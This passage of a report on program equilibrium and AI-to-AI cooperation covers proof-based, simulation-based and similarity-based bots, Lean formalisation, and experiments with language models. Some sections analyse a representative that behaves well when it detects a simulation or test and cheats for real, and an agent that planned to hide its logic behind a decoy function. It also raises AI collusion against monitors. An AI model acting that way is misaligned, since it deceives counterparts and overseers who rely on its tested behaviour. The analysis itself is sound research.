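Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues' proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the work took about two months. Nobody has to trust the agents, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. People still have to check that the definitions, ten of which are at the base, mean what they should.

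About 96,000 of the lines establish one fact, which Critch had assumed in a stronger form: if a statement has a short proof, the system can prove, with a proof of reasonable length, that the short proof exists. Once the foundations were in place, the matches among twelve programs took about 20,000 more lines. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings, which include each program against itself.

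The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search failed. One involves CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everything except CupodBot. It identifies CupodBot by searching for a proof that its opponent is that exact program. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within *k* characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that a search of up to *k* characters found nothing.

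A short paradox shows that such proofs can't always fit within the search limit. Suppose that whenever a search of up to *k* characters fails, there is a proof, also within *k* characters, of what the program then does. Consider a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So its search fails and it defects. By the assumption, there is a proof within *k* characters that it defects, but the search would have found that proof.

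Whenever a search fails, the system can prove that it failed, but the proof may be longer than *k*. How much longer is an open question in logic. If the proof about CupodTrollBot is longer than *k*, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot gets −1, even though CupodTrollBot was going to cooperate.

PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues show that a version with a limit on its proof search exists, which Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. But PrudentBot's second test requires it to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and an opponent like DupocBot does so only because its own proof search fails. The original PrudentBot used stronger axioms for this test. The limited version uses the same limit for every search and has no equivalent of those axioms, so nobody knows whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with itself. The natural thing to try is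 a larger limit for the second test, though this might take a very large amount of computation.

A representative's cooperation should therefore depend on finding something. If it cooperates only because a check found no problems, a rival may have to prove that the check found none.

### What the representative gains

Proof allows cooperation without the identical code that exact matching requires. The representative can keep its own values and code, and the rival can be a paperclip maximiser with a completely different design. Neither has to examine the other's goals. DupocBot's program doesn't mention payoffs, and its choice depends only on whether it can prove what the other program will do. A rival that has adopted this policy doesn't need a separate demonstration that the representative is aligned.

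This kind of cooperation requires the representative to make its behaviour provable. Critch and colleagues observe that DupocBot rewards legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that it can verify within its limit. If a representative always keeps its word but its code is too tangled for DupocBot to verify this, DupocBot treats it the same as a cheat. All the results above are about programs a few lines long. Nobody has a comparable proof about what a large neural network will do in a negotiation.

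Barasz and colleagues say they have "not yet" shown that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They single out the perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the potentially long computations as artificial.

Proof also doesn't guarantee that rivals will include the representative. For any program X, another program can be written to cooperate with everyone except X, and two rivals could do this to a representative even after both had proved its good conduct. Proof doesn't settle the terms of a deal either. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several acceptable outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of bargaining but don't solve it. They find it harder to imagine three agents agreeing on how to divide a fixed prize than two agreeing to cooperate, and the representative's situation is closer to the three-agent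 case.

Requiring strict proof may be less limiting than it looks. In their podcast conversation, Oesterheld and Filan discussed the idea that the proofs may stand for well-founded beliefs. Critch and colleagues similarly argue that, for their results to carry over, an agent must be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs. It must also be able to reason about those derivations and the resources they require, in a language that can express numbers and computable functions. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, so a superintelligence would presumably have them.

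The programs can also behave randomly. In one variant, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. With *q* = 0.9 and large limits, both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent. But these programs still rely on strict proofs about probabilities, so the result doesn't cover an agent whose reasoning might be wrong.

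This matters more for safety than for cooperation. A belief that both sides will cooperate could be self-fulfilling, much as a proof can, since each side acts on it. But FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on its proofs never being false, and even a well-founded belief can be false. A rival that relies on beliefs must again weigh its confidence in the representative against what it would lose by being cheated.

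## Cooperation by simulation

Nobody can yet prove what a large neural network will do in a negotiation, but anyone with its weights and enough computing power can run it. A rival could put a copy of the representative into a simulated negotiation, see what it does and respond in kind. Cooper and colleagues use simulation partly because it works on programs that are too opaque for proofs. Simulation also avoids CliqueBot's problem with extra spaces, because the rival responds the same way to programs that behave the same.

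### Stopping the regress

The obvious program is "run the other program against me and copy what it does". If both sides submit it, each simulation starts another simulation without end, so neither program ever returns an answer. Howard avoided this regress by comparing programs instead of simulating them.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With some small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the other program's move.

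When two grounded FairBots meet, a coin flip eventually makes one of the simulated copies cooperate without simulating further. The copy that simulated it then cooperates too, and so on up the chain, so both real programs cooperate with certainty. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other side's last move. The deepest copy in effect plays the first round, and the real program plays the last.

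Let *N* be the average length of the chain, which is the number of programs that run, counting the real one. The real program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another program, whose own chain has the same average length. So *N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/ε. If ε is 1%, an average of 100 programs run, and 99 of them are simulations.

Filan thought this wasteful because the programs call each other repeatedly without producing new information, while a proof by Löb's theorem takes the same effort whatever ε is. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip the calls. With two grounded FairBots, it could immediately determine that the answer is "cooperate".

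### Why cheating doesn't pay

Suppose the rival submits grounded FairBot and the representative's program cooperates with probability *p*, both in simulations and in reality. The rival then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the representative gains 3 when the rival cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is:

3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*

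If ε is below 2/3, the representative's expected payoff rises with *p*, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. With ε at 1%, always defecting would earn only 0.03. If ε were 90%, always defecting would earn 2.7, because the rival would cooperate most of the time whatever the representative did.

Grounded FairBot can still be exploited slightly, however. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so a rival that uses it and loses 1 whenever it is exploited would lose ε on average to a cheat. That is only 0.01 when ε is 1%, but if the rival lost 100 each time, the average loss would be 1. Reducing ε to 0.01% would bring the average loss back to 0.01 but require 10,000 runs on average. A cautious rival with a lot to lose therefore needs a great deal of computing power or a shortcut like Oesterheld's.

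Grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it would deal fairly with an unconditionally kind representative that PrudentBot would exploit. Filan found this a bit sad, since most objects, such as his water bottle, "cooperate" whatever anyone does to them. Oesterheld was less sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake when the opponent is strategic. The opponent might have chosen at random among CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot then can't distinguish the real encounter from a test run by a program later in the list. This gives rivals a reason to treat a kind representative well, but only if they think someone might be running such tests.

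### Simulation against proof

The two sides don't have to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that grounded FairBot and DupocBot cooperate, leaving aside limits on proof length. Suppose there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot. Then DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot, so it cooperates too. So if there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

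DupocBot only needs to reason about the few lines that toss the coin and run the other program. If those lines control the representative's decision, the rival can prove what it needs to without understanding the network that holds the representative's values.

PrudentBot is stricter, because it requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot. Grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot then earns 3ε and grounded FairBot loses ε, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each of them 2. Oesterheld proposes a version of PrudentBot that requires a proof only that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with grounded FairBot as long as θ is no more than 1 − ε. A representative that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability therefore depends on its rivals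 to tolerate this.

### Three parties

With two rivals, the representative would have to simulate both. Each copy then starts two more unless its coin stops it, and for small ε the copies multiply faster than the coins stop them. Let *h* be the probability that the whole process ends. It ends if the first coin stops it or if both new copies finish, so *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². Cooper and colleagues show that *h* is at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half. With ε at 1%, the program has only about a 1% chance of finishing.

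Simulating one opponent chosen at random keeps the simulations in a single chain, and this is enough in some games. It fails in Cooper and colleagues' game from earlier, in which each rival can give 3 to everyone or keep 8, and the representative can fine one of them. If the representative simulates a rival and sees it keep the 8, that rival may be cheating, or it may be punishing the other rival for cheating in a simulation one level further down, so the representative can't tell which of them to fine.

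Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. A program whose list starts at 0.04 acts at once because 0.04 is below ε, and its action counts as round one. A program whose list starts at 0.35 runs every program with the list from 0.04 onwards, reads their round-one actions and plays round two. The real programs have the whole list, so they run both earlier rounds and play round three. All the copies stop at the same number, and a program that stores its results needs to run each player only once per round.

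With a shared list, such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than its punishment payoff. These are nearly all the payoffs that programs based on matching text can achieve, and they include the 6 that each of the three parties gets from the deal in which both rivals give.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies a related device that simulates all the players together, and proves that using it is equivalent to playing a repeated game. Some of the resulting equilibria are worse for the players than those of the original game. The paper predicts that players would use the device only if each expected to gain, since each would have to opt in. But two rivals could run such a device between themselves without the representative's consent, so the opt-in requirement would not protect it in that case.

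The parties also have to agree on a source of random numbers and a value of ε. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε would still halt, but the neat correspondence with a repeated game would be lost. Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to feed its own to its copies. Two parties may then simulate different histories, and one may punish a third party for cheating that did not happen in the other's simulation.

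Cooper and colleagues illustrate the damage with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who cheats gets 14 and leaves the other two with nothing, unless they both hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate cheats three times in four, and each of the others independently catches him and hires a lawyer three times in four. They both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16, so he averages 10.75. Cheating in return doesn't stop him either, because he still averages more than 10.6. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no set of programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain the equal split.

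The problem goes away when each player's action adds to or subtracts from the payoffs separately, as in the give-or-keep game. In that game, a rival that keeps gains 5. If both other players notice, it loses 3 to the fine and another 3 that the other rival withholds. Each of them notices with probability at least 1 − ε, so the expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε), whether or not they notice at the same time. A rival therefore doesn't gain on average by cheating if 6(1 − ε) is at least 5, which means ε is at most one sixth.

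### Paying to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI manage it. If the AI behaves, it makes $50,000, which she and the company split. If the company has told the AI to cheat, the AI takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice leaves her money in her bank account, where it earns no interest.

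Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. If she always did so, the company would never cheat, but then she could save the fee by trusting it without simulating. In the cooperative equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts it. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Walking away is still an equilibrium.

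How often the company cheats depends on the fee Alice pays to simulate. Trusting without simulating exposes her to a loss of $100,000, so at a cheating rate of 7% her expected loss equals the $7,000 fee. If the fee fell to $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time. Alice would still simulate five times in six, because at that rate the company gains nothing by cheating more. A rival would therefore want the representative to be cheap to simulate, even if it didn't plan to simulate it more often.

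But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, foreseeing the other side's action isn't enough for cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the side that simulates always makes its best reply to what it sees, and the best reply in this game is to defect whatever the other side does. The rival must also be bound to copy the representative's cooperation, as grounded FairBot is.

Simulation can even prevent a deal that would otherwise have worked. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect his earnings with a password. If his partner can simulate him, she can learn the password and steal the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both end up worse off. A representative with secrets to keep could face the same problem.

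### When only one side can run the other

A side with much less computing power may not be able to run the other side's program at all. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives an example called BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent, copies the result, and defects if the simulation takes longer than a second. Although BudgetBot isn't designed to exploit anyone, it may defect against a grounded FairBot because the chain of simulations takes too long. A commenter on the post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to the simulations it starts. This would make the limits explicit, but a party with a small allowance still couldn't run a large program.

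The regress disappears when only one side simulates. If the rival commits to simulating the representative and copying its move, the representative's best response is to cooperate. But the representative has to be sure of that commitment, because a rival that expects unconditional cooperation would rather defect and get a payoff of 3. The representative could instead cooperate only if the rival's program consists of an agreed copying routine. Reading those few lines of text takes far less computing power than running the rival, but the representative also has to know that they control what the rival does.

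One-sided simulation can sustain a deal that two grounded programs with separate random numbers can't. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, a rival has $3 and can keep it or send it to the representative. If the rival sends it, the money doubles to $6, and the representative can either return $4 and keep $2 or keep all $6.

A representative that is greedy with probability *q* averages (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars if the rival runs it once and sends the money only when that run is fair. At *q* = 25% this is $2.25, which is more than the $2 it gets for always being fair. If the rival runs it twice with independent random numbers and requires both runs to be fair, the average falls to (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*). At *q* = 25% this is about $1.69, and no value of *q* above zero gives as much as $2. The representative therefore does best by always being fair, and it never has to simulate anything.

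Repeated sampling of this kind is easy here because the representative's program doesn't call the rival's. Oesterheld notes that if only one side simulates, it could run the other's program 10,000 times. Unequal computing power therefore harms the deal least when the weaker side is the one that must be trusted, although a rival that can rehearse the negotiation in private may also get better terms.

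### Telling a simulation from reality

All of this requires a program to behave in simulations as it would in reality. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated AI either doesn't learn that it is in a simulation or can't react to knowing it. A representative that could always tell the difference would cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real encounter. Against a grounded FairBot, it would get a payoff of 3 and the rival would get −1.

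Imperfect recognition may not be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose the representative recognises a simulation with probability *r* and mistakes the real encounter for a simulation with probability *f*. It cooperates when it thinks it is in a simulation and defects otherwise. If ε is tiny, the rival cooperates with probability close to *r*, so the representative averages about 3*r* − *f*. Honest cooperation gets it 2, so cheating is better only if 3*r* − *f* is more than 2. Cheating averages 2.6 when *r* is 90% and *f* is 10%, but only 1.9 when *r* is 70% and *f* is 20%. A representative that takes everything for a simulation always cooperates, so it gets 2, the same as an honest one.

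When the gain from cheating is larger, simulations must be much harder to recognise. If successful cheating had a payoff of 100 instead of 3, a representative that never mistook reality for a simulation would need to recognise only about 2% of simulations for cheating to be worthwhile.

In the formal models, a program can't tell that it is being simulated, because it receives the other programs and a list of random numbers, just as the real one does. Cooper and colleagues point out that a simulated program also can't tell how many rounds come after its own, much as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

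A real AI also has memories, messages and news about the world, and a simulator would have to fake all of them convincingly. Kovařík and colleagues concede that this may become difficult as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable. Language models already sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. The frequency of such remarks in tests is evidence only about *r*. Determining whether a model could gain from cheating also requires *f*, the rate at which it has the same suspicion in real use.

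Simplified simulations are especially easy to detect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that tests its opponents by running them against CooperateBot. An opponent can defeat the test by calling the program it faces with no opponent as input. CooperateBot ignores its opponents, so it still returns an answer, and the opponent cooperates. A program that examines its opponents crashes, and the opponent defects. The post concludes that programs can always recognise a test that uses such a naive stand-in. A rival therefore has to put its own full program into the simulation, which is why simulating takes so much computation.

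An honest representative has reason to help the rival simulate it accurately. It could leave the decision to a routine that receives only a few inputs, all of which the rival can reproduce exactly, so that nothing the routine receives distinguishes a simulation from the real decision. But the rival would still have to establish that nothing else can influence the routine or override it. Running the routine can't establish this, because repeated simulations won't reveal a deviation that never occurs in a simulation.

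## How much of a program must be visible

In the cases so far, each side could read or run the other's complete program. Real parties will often have less access. A rival might be able to question the representative without seeing its weights, or might know only which company trained it. Duclaux and colleagues call this partial transparency. They extend program games to cover it and study when the parties can still cooperate.

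### Beliefs instead of code

Their model starts from a finite list of programs that either side might submit. Each program now receives a belief instead of the other side's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program on the list, and a rule called a transparency map determines it from the program the other side actually submitted. For example, if the representative submits DupocBot, the rival's program might receive "70% DupocBot, 20% CupodBot, 10% DefectBot".

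At one extreme, the belief always assigns 100% probability to the program the other side submitted, which is the full transparency of the earlier sections. At the other, the belief is the same whatever the other side submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

A program also needs a rule for acting on a belief. In the simplest version, it adds up the probabilities of the programs on the list that it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution level. DupocBot would cooperate with another DupocBot but not with CupodBot or DefectBot, so the belief above gives a total of 70%. A DupocBot with a caution level of 0.6 would therefore cooperate, and one with a caution level of 0.8 would defect.

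Unlike the original, this version of DupocBot has no guarantee against exploitation. Its proofs are correct, but they are about programs on the list, and its actual opponent may be a different program. If the transparency map produced the same belief for DefectBot, DupocBot with a caution level of 0.6 would cooperate with DefectBot and get −1.

### Undetectable deviations

A player has undetectable deviations if it can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. More exactly, take any program π that the player might submit, any belief μ that π might receive, and any action *x*. The list must then contain a program ρ that meets two conditions:

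- The other side receives the same belief whether the player submits π or ρ.
- ρ chooses *x* when it receives μ.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the pure equilibrium outcomes of the original game. (An equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

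To prove this, suppose the two programs are in equilibrium, where the representative's program chooses *a* and the rival's chooses *b*. Let *x* be the representative's best reply to *b*.

1. Some program ρ looks the same to the rival as the representative's program and chooses *x* in this encounter.
2. If the representative submits ρ instead, the rival's program receives the same belief, so it still chooses *b*. The representative gets the payoff for *x* against *b*.
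3. Since the original programs were in equilibrium, this switch can't have raised the representative's payoff. So *a* was already a best reply to *b*.
4. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that *b* was a best reply to *a*. The pair (*a*, *b*) is therefore an equilibrium of the original game.

In the other direction, the players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that always take those actions.

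The first three steps use only the representative's undetectable deviations, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma one opaque side is enough to prevent cooperation. If the representative has undetectable deviations, it defects in every pure equilibrium. The rival can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting, so it defects too. This holds even if the representative can read the rival perfectly.

Cooperation is stable only if the rival's information changes whenever the representative switches from cooperating to cheating. No amount of other information helps. Suppose the list has 1,024 programs, and each has a twin that always makes the opposite choice. Picking out one program takes ten bits, or ten answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A signal that shows which pair the program belongs to, but not which of the two it is, supplies nine of those bits. Each side can still cheat without being detected,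 so both defect.

Now suppose each side receives a single bit about the other. The report on a program is "good" if the program would cooperate on receiving a "good" report about its partner, and "bad" otherwise. Two programs that cooperate on "good" and defect on "bad" will cooperate with each other. A program designed to exploit partners with good reports would get a bad report, and its partner would defect. One bit is enough because it describes how the program would act towards a partner with a good report. A full history of the representative's training would be more like the nine bits, unless the rival could work out from it what the representative will do in this encounter.

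Test results have the same weakness as simulations that the representative can recognise, because the representative can behave differently on any untested input without the rival noticing.

The theorem covers an extreme case in which a deviation can always be disguised. Real deviations may be hard to hide, in which case a weak signal may deter some of them.

### Eight programs and a caution level

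Duclaux and colleagues ran a computational experiment on intermediate cases, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as here. Their list had eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot, and four that simulate their opponent against simple test programs. They gave all eight the same caution level and varied how much the beliefs revealed.

Behavioural and syntactic signals both spread the probability over programs that resemble the real one. For behavioural signals, resemblance depends on the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. For syntactic signals, it depends on the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's source code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

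The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits, so a signal at level 0.5 removes 1.5 bits on average. The table gives the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
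|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency increases. At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium exists at 0.48. Programs that require certainty before they cooperate need full transparency.

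Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. But when the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs become more common, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did. Most populations below the threshold settled on mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled without settling.

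These thresholds come from eight toy programs playing one game, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for superintelligences. Two of the pairings also depend on an open question about proof length, and the table assumes that the proofs don't fit within the search limit. If they do fit, high transparency still produces cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency and then disappear again, so there is no single threshold.

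A more serious limitation is how the programs use their beliefs. In both kinds of signal, whenever transparency is above zero, the belief gives the highest probability to the program the other side actually submitted. A program that always picked the most likely candidate would therefore be right every time, even at a transparency level of 0.01. The eight programs can't do this because they take the probabilities at face value. The transparency level doesn't reflect how much the programs could learn, because it measures what a single random draw from the belief would reveal, while the programs receive the whole belief. The thresholds therefore show how cautious programs respond to vague beliefs, not the minimum transparency a clever rival would need.

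The scale also counts all information about identity equally, so the useless nine-bit signal in the earlier example scores 0.9 and the useful one-bit signal scores 0.1.

Unlike this report, Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AIs mainly as collusion, for instance between a system and the AI that is supposed to monitor it. They suggest that controlling what AIs can know about each other matters for preventing it. Humans who limited transparency to prevent collusion could also make it harder for their own representative to reach agreements.

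### Cooperation from a single number

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, had already studied policies that get much less information about each other. Each policy sees only a number that measures how differently the two make the present decision. The researchers chose this setup partly for practical reasons. For two neural networks to read each other's weights, at least one must take in an input as large as itself, and the researchers knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks this way.

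Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with 1 added to every payoff. Each side chooses a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each side. If both sides choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate.

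Suppose the representative lowers its threshold to 0.9 to cheat occasionally. The gap is now 0.1. The representative cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. The rival cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time. The representative's average payoff is 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than the 2 it got before.

In this example the rival's cooperation falls only half as fast as the representative's. Cheating still lowers the representative's payoff, because the rival's cooperation adds 3 to that payoff and the representative's own cooperation subtracts only 1. If the rival's cooperation added less than 2, the representative would gain by cheating. A noisy signal can therefore support cooperation, but only when the gains from cooperating are large enough.

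In principle, it can be enough for each policy to see a single number that is always 0 or 1. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such signals that covers any outcome in which each side gets at least its punishment payoff. The number is 0 if both sides have submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. The agreed policies carry out the deal if they see 0 and punish if they see 1. This works like CliqueBot, except that the policies don't do the comparison themselves. Whoever calculates the number has to know enough about both policies to do so, and both sides have to trust the result. The paper suggests that a mediator might calculate it.

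The policies only have to be similar in how they decide whether to cooperate. A representative could keep its own values and still count as similar to a paperclip maximiser if the measure of difference ignored those values and couldn't be fooled. If the representative could find a policy that defects but gets the same score as one that cooperates, it could again defect undetected.

A natural measure of difference may also limit how unequal a deal can be. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the measure, that the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and gives both sides the same payoff. That would rule out the deal described earlier, in which the rival cooperates only 60% of the time. The result would help a representative with a weak bargaining position, but it applies only to symmetric games, and a stronger rival could refuse to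 use the measure.

Agents don't necessarily find these equilibria by themselves. Two randomly initialised policies trained against each other generally ended in mutual defection. Policies reached partial cooperation if earlier training had rewarded them for cooperating with copies of themselves and defecting against random policies.

### Telling language models that they are similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) later tested similarity scores on language models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

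Six of the nine models went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and they reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it cooperated 70% of the time, but it went back to always defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

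In the threshold example, a policy that cheats changes the number, and the other side responds. Here, the models receive a fixed score before they choose, so defecting doesn't change what the other player sees. Many of them cooperate because they reason that a similar player will probably make the same choice. Evidential decision theory treats that correlation as a reason to cooperate, but causal decision theory doesn't, because one player's choice has no effect on the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally. A rival that did the same would defect against the representative even at a score of 100%.

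Changing the benchmark behind the score also made almost no difference. Three of the models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. A rival that trusted such scores would be easy to cheat, and a more careful one would ignore them. Kundu and colleagues also found much less cooperation in games with more than two players, and the representative would be in such a game if it faced several rivals.

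### Language models that read each other's programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether 12 language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. The models read 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines, and had to say whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

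The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The task was also easier than a rival's. The programs weren't written to mislead the models, and the models only had to predict behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator, whereas a rival needs to know how the representative will treat it.

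The researchers then had agents built on one model, Kimi K2, write programs and play two games against each other. The first was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In every round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

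Each run had ten matches. For each match, an agent wrote a plan and turned it into a short Python program, which could read the opponent's current program while running. From the second match on, the agent first saw the program its opponent had used in the previous match. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

The agents reacted to the code they read. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first match as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit weaknesses, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

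The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on versions of tit for tat, which look only at the opponent's past moves. This is sensible in a repeated game, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about a single encounter, where a program can judge its opponent only by reading its code.

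One deceptive agent's plan in the Coin Game shows how code can mislead a reader. The agent saw from its opponent's program that the opponent followed a fixed rule, and planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step. It intended to hide the prediction behind a decoy function and a comment about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program included neither, and a careful reader can follow the prediction in the code. A more capable agent would presumably carry out such a plan properly.

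Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of these programs, written without coordination, cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is weak evidence that programs can recognise a suitable partner without matching it exactly. The instructions recommended starting cooperatively and falling back on something like tit for tat, and programs that did so would produce much the same figures without comparing code. The same model also wrote both programs under the same instructions, so neither was designed to pass the other's test and then defect.

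In both experiments, the code that the players could read was a short program that a language model had written for one match. A rival that understood the program would know how the agent would play that match. To predict which program the agent would write for the next match, the rival would have to understand the language model.

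## Reading a neural network's policy from its weights

Nobody knows whether even a superintelligence could understand a language model's weights well enough to predict what the model will do. Joey Marcellino raised the problem in a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed how superintelligences might cooperate by reading each other's source code. He pointed out that this "source code" would probably be a neural network, which doesn't suit formal methods, the techniques for proving that software does what it should, so it is unclear whether the necessary computation is feasible. One reader replied with a guess that superintelligences would no longer be neural networks deep into an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly build better AIs.

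That guess could be right, because a superintelligence that gains from making deals has a reason to redesign itself into something easier to prove things about. But current development may be heading the other way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers several times, in its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. Several AI safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until humans could no longer follow their models' reasoning at all, though a rival superintelligence might still be able to. If a representative did redesign itself, the humans it acts for would also need to know that the new version still shared their goals.

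Duclaux and colleagues count model weights as programs, so the theorems about program games apply to neural networks in principle. But the theorems don't make it easier to find proofs about large networks.

### What a proof about a network involves

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a function of the total. ReLU, a common choice of function, passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. If we fix which units pass on their totals and which pass on zero, a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula, which computers handle well.

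To prove that a network never does something, a verifier searches each pattern of active and inactive units for an input that makes the network do it. If no pattern contains one, the property holds for every input, including the situation a rival fears most and those nobody thought to test. But each extra unit can double the number of patterns, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

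*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that reasons about ReLU units directly and avoids working through most of their on/off patterns. The paper tested the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and the solver could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier techniques could. Those networks were still tiny by today's standards, and the properties it checked were simple ones about a few numerical inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. A rival would first have to express "keeps to the border agreement" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to do that.

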